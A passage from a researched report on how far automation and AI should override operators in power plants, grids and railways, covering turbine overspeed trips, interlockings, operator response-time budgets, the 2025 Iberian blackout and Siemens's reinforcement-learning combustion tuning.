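# Whether machines will override human judgement in critical infrastructure, and what human experience is still worth

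## What machines and operators decide in power plants, grids and railways today

Critical infrastructure means the systems that keep a society's vital functions going, such as electricity supply and transport. Power stations and national grids have operators on shift in control rooms. Railways have drivers and signallers (called dispatchers in some countries), who decide which train goes next over which track. Automatic equipment in all these systems also makes decisions many times a second, most of which nobody ever looks at. Operators can change some of these decisions, but engineers deliberately designed the equipment so that they cannot change others.

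Artificial intelligence is now used in control rooms, and people in these industries disagree about how many of the operator's decisions it will take over. In a machine override, an automatic system blocks, reverses or replaces an operator's command, and in a human override, an operator does the same to an automatic system's decision.

### A gas turbine and its layers of control

A gas turbine compresses air, burns fuel in it and sends the hot gas through rows of blades, which turn a shaft that drives a generator. On a 50-hertz grid, such as Europe's, a large turbine typically has to stay at 3,000 revolutions per minute.

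At the lowest layer, continuous control, a governor regulates a turbine's speed by adjusting its steam or fuel valve. A probe beside the shaft measures the speed by counting the teeth of a wheel as they pass. The controller repeatedly subtracts the measured speed from the wanted speed and moves the valve according to the difference. *Turbine Overspeed Trip Modernization* (2006), a guide from EPRI, the American electricity industry's research institute, describes this loop for steam turbines and extends its guidance to gas turbines. Once the generator has joined the grid, the grid's frequency holds the speed and the governor regulates power instead. The *Power Generation Handbook* explains that it does this by positioning the steam valve or, in a gas turbine, the fuel valve. The operator chooses the output, and the governor moves the valve to produce it.

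A protection system is separate equipment that forces the plant into a safe state when a measurement crosses a limit. This automatic shutdown is called a trip. If the breaker that ties the generator to the grid opens at full load, the generator stops resisting the shaft while the fuel still burns, and the machine speeds up. The governor should cut the fuel in time. If it fails, the overspeed trip shuts the fuel off completely at around 110 percent of rated speed, or 3,300 revolutions per minute for the machine above. The margin is narrow because the force on a blade is F = mω²r, where m is the blade's mass, r is its distance from the axis and ω is the speed of rotation. Ten percent more speed therefore means 21 percent more force, and a blade that breaks loose can go through the casing.

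The older form of the trip has no electronics. A weight sits off-centre in the shaft, held in by a spring. As the shaft speeds up, the weight pulls harder against the spring until it moves outward and strikes a trigger. In the steam turbines that EPRI describes, the trigger releases the hydraulic pressure that keeps the stop valves open, and springs drive them shut. Newer machines use electronic sensors, often three, and trip when two detect overspeed. FM Global's *Gas Turbines* (2019), an insurer's guide to preventing losses, reports that this voting improves reliability and reduces false trips. FM Global also calls for the trip to be independent of the governor, so that one fault cannot disable both, and Turbomachinery Magazine's *overspeed protection system design verification and testing* gives the same rule. An operator can also trip the turbine with a button, but EPRI thinks he is extremely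 unlikely to press it in time.

An independent trip can still fail. In November 1991, the protection failed at the Salem nuclear station in the United States, and an overspeed wrecked a turbine, with an explosion and fires. In its guide, EPRI attributes the accident to a combination of failed components, tests that had not revealed them, inadequate maintenance, design faults and human error. Insurers estimated for the same guide that half of all catastrophic overspeeds at power plants had happened during tests of mechanical trips. To run such a test, staff may have to switch off the electronic trip and deliberately run the turbine too fast. So even where a machine makes the final decision in an emergency, it can fail because of mistakes people made when setting, testing or repairing it.

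Operators work mostly in supervisory control, setting goals and monitoring the automatic systems that do the moment-to-moment work. FM Global's account of turbine exhaust temperature shows the operator acting between the automatic controller and the automatic shutdown, or trip. Normally the controller holds back fuel when the temperature reaches its limit. If a fault lets the temperature climb further, an alarm sounds, and the operator has time to reduce the load and avoid a trip. If the temperature still climbs, the turbine trips. A compressor surge, a violent reversal of the airflow, is so brief that FM Global recommends an immediate trip without waiting for the operator. When a detector finds metal chips in a roller bearing, FM Global recommends a procedure under which staff shut the machine down at once and look for the source.

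At the top level, people plan over hours, days or months when the plant runs, at what output, and when it stops for maintenance. Software increasingly helps them do this. Gerhard Koch, a vice president at Siemens Energy, which sells such software, writes in POWER that the company's tools forecast prices and help operators find the most economical schedule.

On a power grid, relays disconnect a faulty line before anyone in the control room knows of the fault. Operators then reroute power and order generators to raise or lower their output, and planners set the next day's schedule.

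### A railway line, and a route the signaller cannot set

On a railway, the driver usually provides continuous control by operating the power and brake. The signaller supervises, and the timetable is the plan. One of the two forms of protection acts on the signaller and the other on the driver.

An interlocking is the logic that prevents signals and points from being set for conflicting routes. Points, called switches in America, are the movable rails that guide a train from one track to another. Suppose train A is on a main line and train B is on a branch that joins it, and both need the same track beyond the points. When the signaller sets the route for A, the interlocking checks that the points lie for the main line, locks them there, and only then allows A's signal to show proceed. The signaller might then misread the diagram and request B's route too, which needs the points set the other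 way. The interlocking keeps the points locked and B's signal at danger.

The signaller can put train A's signal back to danger. But if A is already close, the points stay locked until it has passed or has had enough time to stop. Otherwise the points might move under a train that could not brake in time. Once A is clear of the junction, the lock releases and the signaller can set the route for train B.

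Machines could block a railway signalman's decision long before computers. In a mechanical signal box, each lever moves a steel bar, and the bars cross in a grid so that pulling one lever obstructs any lever that would conflict with it. *On the Fixed Signals of Railways*, a text of 1874, traces the idea to a Mr Gregory, who in 1843 gathered the signal chains at Bricklayers' Arms Junction in London into one frame, with a linkage between the stirrups that worked them. The growing number of junctions had shown that signals and switches might conflict. By 1873 the London and North Western Railway alone had 13,000 interlocked levers. After the Armagh collision of 1889, the British Parliament passed the *Regulation of Railways Act 1889*, which empowered the Board of Trade to order railway companies to interlock their points and signals.

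The other form, automatic train protection, can override the driver. Equipment on board compares the train's speed with the highest speed from which it could still stop or slow down in time. A train travelling at speed v and braking at rate b needs a distance of v²/2b to stop. At 40 metres per second (144 kilometres an hour) and a braking rate of 0.8 metres per second squared, that is 1,000 metres, so the driver must start braking at least that far from a stop signal. A real system adds a safety margin, usually warns the driver earlier, and applies the brakes if the driver does not.

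### Three things that "override" can mean

People who say machines will override operators may be making any of three claims, and evidence for one can be poor evidence for another.

People who say that machines override human judgement may mean that the machine acts without anyone's approval. A turbine governor does this all day, but it takes no authority from the operator, who chose the output and can change it. The same is true of systems that set train routes automatically, as long as the signaller can step in.

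Or they may mean that the machine blocks a command. A basic interlocking only blocks commands that break its rules, and the signaller makes every other choice, including which train goes first. The rules can sometimes block a safe route, for example when a failed track sensor reports a train where there is none.

Whether a person can override the machine depends on their role and on when they try. While the overspeed trip is closing the fuel valves, no one on shift can hold them open. Afterwards the operator can restart the turbine, and an engineer can change the speed at which it trips. On the railway, operating rules commonly let a signaller authorise a driver to pass a signal that has failed at danger, slowly and ready to stop. This is a fallback, a way of running the system, usually more slowly, when the automatic system is off or not trusted.

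Automatic train protection fits all three descriptions while the brakes are on, but most proposals for AI fit only one. A forecast that software will soon adjust a turbine without approval does not imply that the operator will lose the power to stop it.

Mail & Guardian's *The Best AI System Is Not the One That Never Fails* (2026), a South African opinion piece, distinguishes human override, the authority to overrule an AI, from fallback, a way to work without it. An operator may have every right to switch the AI off, but if nobody practises the manual method any more and other sources of information have disappeared, switching it off only removes a tool he depends on.

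### Four modes of oversight

Researchers have tried to define more precisely how much of a decision should stay with a person. In *Resilience Meets Autonomy*, Sharma and Pursiainen (2026) distinguish four modes for AI in critical infrastructure.

| Mode | What the person does | Where they would use it |
|---|---|---|
| Fully automated (human out of the loop) | Nothing in routine running; the system works within limits and fallbacks fixed beforehand | Balancing load within milliseconds; stopping an electrical failure from spreading |
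| Human on the loop | Watches, and can interrupt, override or take back control | Predictive maintenance; steady running |
| Human in the loop | Approves high-impact or safety-critical actions before they happen | Restoring service; reconfiguring a system |
| Human in command | Sets goals, safety limits and the thresholds for escalation | Large failures, cyber-warfare, disaster recovery |

When an operator is "on the loop", the machine acts unless the operator stops it, whereas an operator "in the loop" must approve an action before the machine takes it. Requiring approval is a sensible default when a hasty action could do great harm, as in switching power back on to a damaged network, but a terrible one when delay is the danger.

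Sharma and Pursiainen treat the modes as complementary, so one system may use several at once or switch between them. A team of academics and industry engineers writing for BCS, the British computing institute, reaches a similar view from work on cyber-defence in plants. They advise breaking a system into tasks, judging the automation of each one separately, and stating whether the machine or the operator makes the final decision. The gas turbine fits this approach well, since its overspeed trip is fully automated while the operator still chooses the output.

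The scheme fits the interlocking less well because all four modes are ways for a person to check a machine's actions, whereas in a signal box the machine checks the person's. It is also a proposal, which Sharma and Pursiainen base on standards, law and research on crises. They did not run a trial comparing how operators perform under each mode.

### The two positions

The debate over how to divide work between people and machines is older than AI. In 1951 the psychologist Paul Fitts listed what men do best and what machines do best. AI adds the learned controller, which uses machine learning to derive its rule for acting from data. An engineer can write out the rules of a railway interlocking and check them one by one. Software built on machine learning may be much harder to check, and the team writing for BCS notes that it is not necessarily deterministic, which makes its effects on a plant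 hard to predict and its approval hard to obtain.

Those who expect authority to pass to machines anyway tend to describe a gradual process. Timo Lindfors, who runs the network business of the IT supplier Advania, told the Finnish outlet ETN that AI in factory data networks would at first receive only tasks whose possible damage people can contain, with an automatic way to undo its mistakes. Then, in translation, "as things work, the limits are loosened". Later the AI would simulate a change before making it, and later still a second AI would detect and repair harm done by the first. Kristian Bay Næss of the oil company Aker BP says in Koch's article that "the future is autonomous." His company is building three platforms in the North Sea, two of them normally unmanned, which staff will run from Stavanger, and it hopes eventually to start them up with one button.

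This argument is serious because no step requires anyone to decide that operators are unnecessary. Each loosening is justified by the good record of the one before. Koch adds that experienced operators are retiring faster than they can pass on what they know. Comparisons with people are also often unfair to machines. Joe Collis, a director at the British infrastructure contractor Amey who otherwise defends human expertise, concedes in *Engineering intelligence* (2026) that the industry overestimates the impact of one wrong AI decision while accepting many human decisions based on "little more than intuition".

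These statements are weak evidence that the transfer is under way, though, and most come from companies with something to sell. Lindfors knew of no Finnish plant where AI changes the network without a person's approval. Koch says operators keep final authority and calls full autonomy "a long-term vision". Siemens' *AI to power the next phase of clean energy transition* reports a 2025 survey of 1,400 senior executives, in which 59 percent of energy leaders said they plan major investments in autonomous systems for grids. That figure measures intentions at a time when vendors are promoting the idea hard. The BCS team calls more automation "ultimately inevitable", but it means some degree of automation in cyber-defence.

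The opposing view is that experience, context and improvisation will stay decisive. Collis writes that AI lacks "context, experience, and ethical judgement", and that a model may flag a bridge for repair, but only an experienced engineer can weigh how the repair would affect the wider system. *Even in autonomy, human insight remains* (Gibson, 2026) reports the views of two sales executives at the automation supplier Schneider Electric. Its typical case is a seasoned field operator who notices an odd sound or vibration before any alarm goes off. This surely happens, but FM Global already expects large gas turbines to have vibration sensors on their bearings, and trending software can also pick up slow changes. An operator's hearing is most useful where no sensor has been fitted, and how often that is the case varies by plant.

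A better argument for human judgement is that people can respond to events nobody anticipated. Sharma and Pursiainen argue that AI handles the kinds of variation found in its training data, but the worst infrastructure crises are cascades that nobody modelled. People can then draw on past experience, imagine other courses of action and make moral as well as practical judgements. Fred Werner of the International Telecommunication Union, in *Can AI be relied upon to run mission-critical systems*, cites the computer scientist Thomas Dietterich on a related point. Studies at Berkeley found air traffic controllers and nuclear operators highly reliable in dangerous work, which Dietterich credits to their habit of looking for near misses and their ability to improvise. These are largely strengths of teams, whose members know when to defer to one another, so they lend less support to a lone operator's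 hunch. Werner's remarks about what AI cannot do are undated and may well be out of date. Sharma and Pursiainen also concede that stress, overload and bias degrade human judgement in the same crises where they want to keep it.

Neither camp wants to hand the overspeed trip back to the operator, and neither proposes that software should decide which towns lose power in a national emergency. They disagree about the supervisory work in between, where an operator has minutes or hours to act and software can increasingly do the same job. Even there, a formal right to make the final decision may give operators little real control. *Why it’s hard for humans to have the final say over AI*, an opinion column in The Straits Times, cites the speed of the machines, people's readiness to trust them, and unclear responsibility when something goes wrong.

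### What to ask of a single decision

A single decision is easier to judge than the future of operators in general. For example, a plant owner might want software to reduce the load by itself when the exhaust-temperature alarm sounds.

1. How much time is there between the first sign of trouble and the last moment at which action still helps? This is the time budget, and if it is shorter than the operator needs, the decision has to be automatic.
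2. How well do the software and the operator do on this same task, on a real turbine or a faithful simulator? On a railway the comparison is with signallers and drivers.
3. Has the operator met this situation often enough, and learned afterwards whether he was right, for his experience to deserve trust?
4. If the two disagree, who may overrule whom, and does the turbine end up in a safe state either way?
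5. After years of watching the software do it, could the operator still do it himself? He may be out of the loop, meaning slow or wrong when he has to take over, or show automation bias, accepting the machine's output and overlooking evidence against it.
6. Who answers for the damage if the load comes off too late, or comes off for no reason, and what oversight does the law require of the owner?

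## Working out how much time a decision allows

The strongest reason for leaving a decision to a machine is that no person could make it in time. Engineers can check whether this is true of any single decision. They start with the time available and subtract the time an operator needs to notice the first sign of trouble, work out its cause, choose a response and carry it out, then subtract the time the plant needs to react. If any time is left, a person can make the decision.

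A plant owner who wants software to reduce a gas turbine's load when the exhaust-temperature alarm sounds could compare the time available with the time an operator needs. In this invented example, the temperature will reach the level at which the turbine trips six minutes after the alarm. The operator takes half a minute to notice the alarm, two minutes to check that the turbine really is hot and that no sensor has failed, and half a minute to enter a lower load. The turbine then takes a minute to cool, for a total of four minutes, which leaves two to spare. But if twenty other alarms were sounding, the check alone might take five minutes, and the turbine would trip before it had cooled. The owner therefore needs to know how often the operator will be too slow, which an average response time doesn't show.

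Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation expects evidence for both the time available and the time required. Under its guidance for inspectors, *Early initiation of safety systems* (2024), engineers find the time available by modelling the fault, and the time required by analysing the task, running it on a simulator or watching people do it.

### A gas turbine that suddenly loses its load

A short calculation gives the time available for a decision when a turbine's generator breaker opens at full load. Engineers describe how hard a machine is to speed up by its inertia constant H, measured in seconds. H is the energy in the spinning shaft at rated speed divided by the machine's rated power, so an H of 5 seconds means that the shaft holds as much energy as the machine delivers in five seconds at full power.

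Once the breaker opens, all the power that the fuel still supplies goes into speeding up the shaft. If ω is the speed as a fraction of rated speed and P is the driving power as a fraction of rated power, the speed starts to rise at

dω/dt ≈ P/(2H).

With full power (P = 1) and H = 5 seconds, the shaft gains about 10 percent of its normal speed in one second, which is where the overspeed trip usually acts. A more accurate calculation uses the energy in the shaft, which is proportional to Hω². This gives H(ω² − 1) = Pt, so ω reaches 1.1 after 1.05 seconds. At half power it takes 2.1 seconds.

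The second equation also shows how delay increases the force on a blade. The force is proportional to ω², and ω² = 1 + Pt/H, so at full power it grows by a fifth of its normal value every second. If the fuel stayed on for three seconds, the shaft would reach 126 percent of rated speed and the blades would carry 60 percent more force than normal. An operator who expected the breaker to open and already had a finger on the trip button might just manage to press it in time, but one who was doing anything else would not. This is why EPRI's guide to overspeed trips says the button is so unlikely to be pressed in time.

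This calculation simplifies real machines. The governor normally starts to close the fuel valve at once, a gas turbine's compressor takes more power as it speeds up, and H differs from one machine to another. These corrections can add a second or two, which is still too little time for an operator to act. The trip also takes time. If it stops the driving power 0.3 seconds after detecting 110 percent, the speed peaks near 113 percent, so designers have to set the trip well below the speed at which the rotor would fail.

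### From minutes to the chance of a mistake

When an operator has minutes to decide, the question is how likely he is to get it right in that time. The classic figures come from the American nuclear industry. Sandia National Labs' *Handbook of human-reliability analysis with emphasis on nuclear power plant applications* (NUREG/CR-1278) gives a method for estimating the chance of human error in a nuclear plant. Its diagnosis curve relates the time since a clear warning to the chance that the control-room team has still not worked out what is wrong.

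Engineers usually quote four values from the handbook's nominal curve for the chance that the team has not yet worked out the problem: 1 (certain) at one minute, 1 in 10 at ten minutes, 1 in 100 at twenty and 1 in 1,000 at thirty. Between ten and thirty minutes, the chance is p = 10^(−t/10), with t in minutes, so it falls tenfold every ten minutes. After that the curve flattens. Mistakes in carrying out the response add to the chance of failure.

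The figures are less exact than they look. They rest largely on expert judgement, since serious nuclear emergencies are too rare to provide enough data, and the handbook gives them wide margins of uncertainty. They also describe a team diagnosing an abnormal event. The curve is probably too pessimistic for an operator who has one alarm with one rehearsed response, and so has much less to work out. It is still in use, and the American nuclear regulator, the NRC, includes tables from the handbook's method in its training course on human reliability.

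Nuclear designers avoid relying on human action in the first half hour after a fault. The UK's Office for Nuclear Regulation expects safety systems to start automatically for any fast-acting fault, typically one that needs a response in less than 30 minutes, and to need no human action for about that long. Guidance from the International Atomic Energy Agency gives 30 minutes as a possible minimum before a safety analysis relies on an action in the control room, and 60 minutes for an action elsewhere in the plant.

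Regulators differ on when to start counting the time an operator has. Britain's ONR starts when the operator becomes aware of the problem, while the association of western European nuclear regulators starts at the event that caused it. If a fault stays hidden for ten minutes, the operator then has 30 minutes under the British rule but only 20 under the other. Anyone who borrows a time limit from another industry should first check when the count starts.

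The half-hour rule is a cautious assumption for designers. Operators don't necessarily need half an hour, and they may start a safety system sooner. Designers may rely on earlier operator action if they can justify it, but the western European regulators then require clear procedures and regular practice on a full simulator. ONR also drops the 30-minute assumption when engineers estimate a plant's overall risk, and asks for their best estimate of how long people take. It accepts that the rule may have little value at simpler facilities, where fewer things can go wrong and faults are easier to diagnose.

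The American Nuclear Society's standard *Time Response Design Criteria for Nuclear Safety Related Operator Actions* (1984) set out when a designer could leave a safety action to an operator and when the protection had to be automatic. The society's successor standard, *Time Response Criteria for Manual Actions at Nuclear Power Plants* (2019), covers how to calculate and validate the time such actions need.

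Chemical plants and refineries commonly use a cruder rule. Their engineers list the independent barriers between a fault and an accident and credit each one with reducing the risk by some factor. An operator who answers an alarm usually gets a factor of ten at most, which means the engineers assume he will fail at least one time in ten. With the full factor of ten, a tank that would otherwise overflow once in ten years is expected to overflow once in a hundred. The operator gets credit only if he has enough time, often at least ten minutes, and only if the fault has not also disabled the alarm. A second alarm to the same operator normally gets no credit, because whatever made him miss the first may make him miss the second. A well-designed automatic trip can get a factor of a hundred or more.

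All these rules depend on someone having foreseen the fault and knowing roughly how fast it develops. In April 2025, grid operators in Spain faced a fault that Europe had not seen before.

### Spain, 28 April 2025: half an hour of warning

At 12:33 that day, the electricity systems of mainland Spain and Portugal collapsed, and more than 50 million people lost power. Spain lost 25,638 megawatts of load and Portugal lost 5,900, according to Digital Substation. ENTSO-E's *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026), published in March 2026 by the association of Europe's transmission system operators, calls it the first blackout in Europe caused by excessive voltage. According to ENTSO-E's *28 April 2025 Blackout* (2026), the two leaders of the 49-member panel came from Austria and Hungary, which the blackout had not affected, but the panel also included members from Spain's grid operator and regulator.

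The trouble began with oscillations, in which power and voltage swing back and forth between parts of the grid. The first lasted from 12:03 to 12:08, with one swing about every 1.6 seconds, and mainly affected the Iberian peninsula. In *Iberian blackout*, the engineer Janusz Bialek (2026) attributes it to faulty controls at a solar plant that the investigators have not named. The second lasted from 12:19 to 12:22, with one swing about every five seconds, and set Iberia swinging against eastern Europe, a pattern engineers had known about for years.

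Bialek lists three remedies for swings between regions: raise the voltage, connect more lines, and reduce the flow of power from one region to another. The operators used all three. They raised the voltage, which had at times been too low during the oscillations, by switching off some shunt reactors, large coils that lower the voltage when connected to the grid. They also reconnected ten 400-kilovolt lines and reduced exports to France by cutting solar output in the south.

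These measures ended the oscillations, but they also raised the voltage. The link is reactive power, which is energy that flows back and forth in an alternating-current system without doing any work. Equipment that absorbs it lowers the voltage and equipment that produces it raises the voltage. A transmission line does both. It produces an amount proportional to the square of its voltage V, which hardly varies, and absorbs an amount proportional to the square of the current I, which varies a lot:

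Q = aV² − bI²,

where Q is the line's net production and a and b depend on the line. Suppose one line carries the whole current and the operators connect an identical line beside it. Each now carries I/2, so together they absorb 2b(I/2)² = bI²/2, which is half as much as before, while they produce twice as much. Reducing exports also lowers the current and so raises the voltage further.

The operators followed a protocol that the Spanish and French grid companies had agreed. One of its main measures was to run the direct-current link to France at a fixed power, which Red Eléctrica (2025), the company that runs Spain's transmission grid, describes as highly effective over the years. The UK Energy Research Centre's *Reflections From the Iberian Blackout* (2026) points out that system operators had developed such measures from long experience, and that here the measures made a different problem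 worse. Half an hour was enough time for the operators to treat the oscillations, but it is much less clear whether they could also have foreseen the effect on voltage.

By 12:32 the oscillations had subsided and the voltage on the main network had settled below 420 kilovolts, the upper limit that most of Europe uses.

### Ninety seconds

The voltage then began to rise again as large solar and wind plants reduced their output by about 500 megawatts. Under Spanish rules at the time, these plants absorbed reactive power in a fixed proportion to their output, so they now absorbed less, which raised the voltage. The high voltage made plants disconnect, and each disconnection raised the voltage for those still connected. The times and quantities below come from the final report and Power Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout*.

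| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| From 12:32:00 | Voltage rises; large renewable plants cut about 500 MW; a further 208 MW of small wind and solar plants ramp down or disconnect |
| 12:32:57 | A transformer near Granada trips and cuts off 355 MW |
| 12:33:16 | 727 MW of solar generation near Badajoz disconnects |
| 12:33:17 | Another 928 MW of solar and wind generation starts to disconnect in several provinces |
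| 12:33:19 | Spain and Portugal begin to fall out of step with the rest of Europe; automatic load shedding starts |
| 12:33:21 | The alternating-current lines to France trip |
| 12:33:24 | The direct-current line to France, still running at constant power, disconnects last |

Nineteen seconds passed between the Granada trip and the next large loss, at Badajoz. Even an operator who had begun responding at 12:32:00 would have had only 76 seconds before the Badajoz plants tripped. In that time he would have had to recognise that this voltage rise differed from the others that morning, decide which reactors to connect, and connect them.

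Spain had shunt reactors that could have helped, but ENTSO-E found that only about 58 percent of their capacity was in use at 12:32. Staff switched the reactors by hand, and had taken some out of service minutes earlier, during the oscillations. The reactors they had reconnected helped steady the voltage until 12:32, but they could not connect the rest in time. An expert quoted by Science Media Centre Spain said that deciding and switching by hand took too long for events that fast. The problem was also harder to detect because, according to the panel's findings as reported by pv magazine, operators could not see in real time the gap between the reactive power the system needed and what generators were supplying.

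The panel recommended that grid companies control shunt reactors automatically. Power Magazine presents this as a firm instruction, but Enlit's *Final ENTSO-E report sheds light on 'multiple factors' that caused Iberia blackout* (2026) describes it as a call to analyse the options in detail and consider a common European approach. The recommendations are voluntary.

Other countries already automate this job. EPRI's *Review of the Iberian Peninsula incident investigation* (2026) reports that the French grid company switches about half of its reactors and similar devices automatically. In Sweden in 2022, automatic controllers responded to a seven-second fault by switching 35 such devices in quick succession, faster than any control room could have done by hand. EPRI thinks this helped to prevent a collapse. The Swedish case is encouraging, but it doesn't prove that automatic reactors would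 have prevented Spain's blackout, because it began with a short circuit rather than a slow rise in voltage. The panel's simulations did show that more reactive power in reserve could have prevented the cascade, and the idle reactors were the obvious source of some of it.

### The hours before

The operators had more than 76 seconds to decide, because there were signs of trouble before 12:32. Voltage had been growing more variable since about nine that morning, and EPRI reports that at around 10:30 it rose far enough to disconnect a customer from the transmission network. In EPRI's view, many grid companies would then have operated more cautiously, typically by starting hydroelectric plants that can steady the voltage and damp oscillations. The Spanish operators instead kept switching reactors and lines, taking more than a hundred manual actions that morning. In one ten-minute period they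 disconnected 17 reactors and reconnected five lines.

This pace caused another difficulty because the software that warns operators what might go wrong next typically runs every five, ten or fifteen minutes. If they switch equipment several times between two runs, the latest warning is based on the grid as it was before those changes. EPRI notes that operators normally pause between actions for this reason. EPRI could not establish which tools the Spanish control room had or what warnings they gave.

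EPRI worked from the panel's interim findings, under contract to Iberdrola and Endesa, two power companies with an interest in who is blamed. Bialek notes that in April 2026 the Spanish competition authority opened proceedings over the blackout against both the grid operator and power companies. Red Eléctrica told the press that it "did not fail". The argument about the warning software is sound whoever paid for it, but the claim that operators should have changed their approach at 10:30 is easier to make in hindsight.

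People had made some of the decisive choices even earlier. A generator that could have helped control the voltage became unavailable the night before, and nobody replaced it. According to UKERC, Red Eléctrica had also recognised that renewable plants should help control the voltage, but it was waiting for regulators to approve new rules, a delay that faster equipment would not have shortened.

### Automatic equipment that acted too soon, or on the wrong quantity

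The blackout shows equally well what can go wrong when machines decide quickly. Protection systems at the plants, or at the substations that connected them, automatically disconnected the generators that were lost between 12:32:57 and 12:33:18. Overvoltage can destroy equipment, so a trip may be right for the individual plant. But at some plants the owners or installers had set the trip at a lower voltage than the rules allowed. Some protection also acted instantly, although a short delay would have let a brief peak pass. Bialek points out that the early trips came while the voltage on the transmission network was still below Spain's upper limit of 435 kilovolts.

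Generators had to stay connected only up to 435 or 440 kilovolts, depending on their age, so a grid at its permitted maximum was already only zero to five kilovolts below the point where they could disconnect. Small rooftop solar systems also tripped, which grid operators could not see, and data from two manufacturers link those trips to the rise in voltage.

An operator could not have made these decisions faster or better, but many of the machines would have done less harm if they had waited. Someone had chosen their settings months or years earlier, with plenty of time, and apparently nobody had checked them against the needs of the whole grid. The panel wants grid companies to check the settings now and to investigate every unexpected trip in normal operation. Modern Power Systems' *Six months after the Iberian blackout* reports that the panel struggled to obtain good data from several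 Spanish companies, and Bialek says the causes of many trips are still unknown.

Load shedding, the last automatic defence, operated in both countries on 28 April in line with the requirements but failed to stop the collapse. When generation falls short, the frequency drops, and relays disconnect blocks of customers until supply and demand balance again. Load shedding responds to low frequency, but high voltage caused this collapse. Disconnecting customers lowers the current in the lines further and removes equipment that absorbs reactive power, so the voltage rises and more generators trip. EPRI warns that on a grid with poor voltage control, load shedding can speed up a collapse.

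Significantly higher inertia would not have kept Spain and Portugal synchronised with the rest of Europe either, according to the panel's conclusion, which UKERC quotes. This differs from the single turbine, where a larger H gives more time because it slows the change in speed.

A fast defence such as load shedding can also fail against the kind of disturbance it was designed for, if the disturbance is larger than its designers planned for. ENTSO-E's *4 July 2025 grid incident in the Czech Republic* (2026) describes how the loss of an overloaded line that day led to part of the Czech grid being cut off from the rest. The imbalance between generation and demand in that area was so large that load shedding could not stop the frequency from falling, and the area collapsed immediately.

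### Up to sixteen hours to restore supply

After the collapse, the time available for decisions went from seconds to hours. Most power stations need outside electricity to start, so staff brought in power from France and Morocco. They also started plants that can start without it, connected nearby customers to them, and tried to join the resulting small grids together.

Attempts to restore power from local plants failed in Galicia, Andalusia and several other regions, so staff had to re-energise those areas from their neighbours. Some plants that should have started unaided had difficulty doing so. Solar generation that nobody could control unbalanced the small grids. Local network companies and generators also lost their voice links, though those of the national grid operators kept working. Portugal had its grid fully back at 00:22 and Spain at about 04:00. Some places in Spain had been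 without power for 16 hours.

People who want to keep operators in charge can fairly cite this restoration work, because it involved several companies and equipment in unknown condition, and the staff had to change their approach when the first one failed. It is weaker evidence that people do this better than software would, since no automatic system attempted it. The difficulties suggest that the staff could have been quicker with better communications and more practice, and the panel recommended regular restoration drills.

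### Where speed settles the matter

The overspeed trip will always have to be automatic, because a turbine speeds up too quickly for an operator to decide whether to trip it. Even if an engineer doubled the turbine's inertia to H = 10 seconds, the operator would have only two seconds. Alarms, displays and training can't add to that time, so a regulator would gain nothing by requiring a person's approval.

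The Spanish reactors are a different case because earlier decisions caused much of the shortage of time. If Spain had kept to the European limit of 420 kilovolts, the grid would have had a margin of 15 to 20 kilovolts before generators were free to disconnect. More plants able to control the voltage would have slowed the rise, and a display of missing reactive power might have alerted the operators earlier. Automation is the right answer when time is short and nobody can extend it at a reasonable cost. Where somebody can, the owner can choose between a faster machine and a larger margin, and might sensibly want both. EPRI recommends larger margins until operators have better tools and training for the way grids now behave. Larger margins cost money every day, while a blackout on this scale comes perhaps once in decades, so the pressure to run with less margin and rely on fast equipment is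 likely to persist.

Speed also has no bearing on whether a machine's decision is good. The overvoltage protection that cut off Spanish solar plants acted within the time available. Whoever automates the reactors will have to decide at what voltage they switch, how long they wait and how to keep them from working against one another. There are months to make those decisions, and engineers can test the settings before anyone depends on them.

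For the gas turbine with the hot exhaust, six minutes is enough time for the software and usually for the operator. The owner could let the software act only if the operator has done nothing after three minutes. This would protect the turbine on a bad night with twenty alarms and leave ordinary nights to the operator. Whether it would be better to let the software act at once depends on whether the software or the operator is more reliable at distinguishing a hot turbine from a broken sensor.

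## Comparing learned controllers with engineers at running gas turbines and process plants

The only way for a plant owner to find out whether software or an operator is better at telling a hot turbine from a broken sensor is to test both. Companies have already compared software with experts at combustion tuning, the adjustment of a turbine's flame. Machines probably have their best chance of beating experts at this task, because it involves many measurements, the right setting changes with the weather, and a slightly wrong setting does little immediate harm.

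### Tuning the flame by hand

Each burner in a modern gas turbine receives fuel through several lines. Most of the gas mixes with plenty of air before it burns. This lean mixture burns relatively cool, which limits nitrogen oxides (NOx), pollutants that form much faster in a hotter flame. But a lean flame is unstable. It can flicker in step with sound waves in the combustion chamber, making the pressure pulsate, sometimes hard enough to fatigue the metal. A small pilot flame with a richer mixture steadies the main flame but produces more NOx. Tuning mostly means choosing the fuel split, the share of gas that goes to each line.

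Less pilot gas lowers NOx but risks pulsation and wear, while a hotter flame makes the turbine more efficient but raises NOx. The best split also changes with air temperature, humidity and the composition of the gas. *Steigerung der Informationseffizienz im Reinforcement-Learning* (Schneegaß, 2008), a doctoral thesis written at Siemens, describes pulsation as a problem that is hard to predict and can force a turbine to cut its output or shut down.

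To tune a turbine by hand, a specialist holds it at a steady load and shifts fuel between lines in small steps while watching the NOx and pressure readings. He finds where each becomes unacceptable, picks a setting in between, and repeats the work at other loads. The turbine follows the resulting schedule until his next visit, typically when the season changes or after an overhaul. Because the schedule has to work through every cold night and change of gas until then, even an excellent specialist must leave a margin and give up some performance.

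### What Siemens's controller measures, changes and aims for

Siemens used reinforcement learning, in which a program receives a numerical reward for the results of its actions and learns which actions earn the most reward over time. Schneegaß's thesis describes an early version, which used 1.26 million records from a commercial turbine, one every five seconds, or about 73 days of running. The researchers chose 20 of more than 2,000 recorded quantities to describe the turbine's state, including power, pulsation, humidity, and several temperatures and pressures. The controller could move the pilot gas valve and the inlet guide vanes, adjustable blades that regulate how much air enters the compressor.

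The reward was

R = (P − P_max)/P_c − 2·[D − D_limit]₊² + b,

where P is the power, P_max the maximum power, P_c a reference power, D the pulsation and b a constant. The bracket [ ]₊ counts as zero while the pulsation is below its limit. In the thesis's scaled units, exceeding the limit by 0.1 costs 0.02 and exceeding it by 0.2 costs 0.08. The first small excess is therefore almost free, and a controller that gains power by it will usually take it. An engineer who regarded the limit as absolute would have to write a different formula.

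A second simulation, of another type of turbine, added NOx to the reward and let the controller divide the fuel among several lines. Neither reward formula included efficiency or wear directly, although pulsation is a partial proxy for wear. A later Siemens patent, *Controlling a turbine with a recurrent neural network* (Dull, Udluft and Weichbrodt, 2017), lists efficiency and the mechanical and thermal loads on the combustion chamber among the quantities a reward may include.

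An action can also do its damage later, so the program estimates the total reward that will follow from it. If s is the present state, a the action and s′ the state that results, this total is

Q(s, a) = R + γQ(s′, a′),

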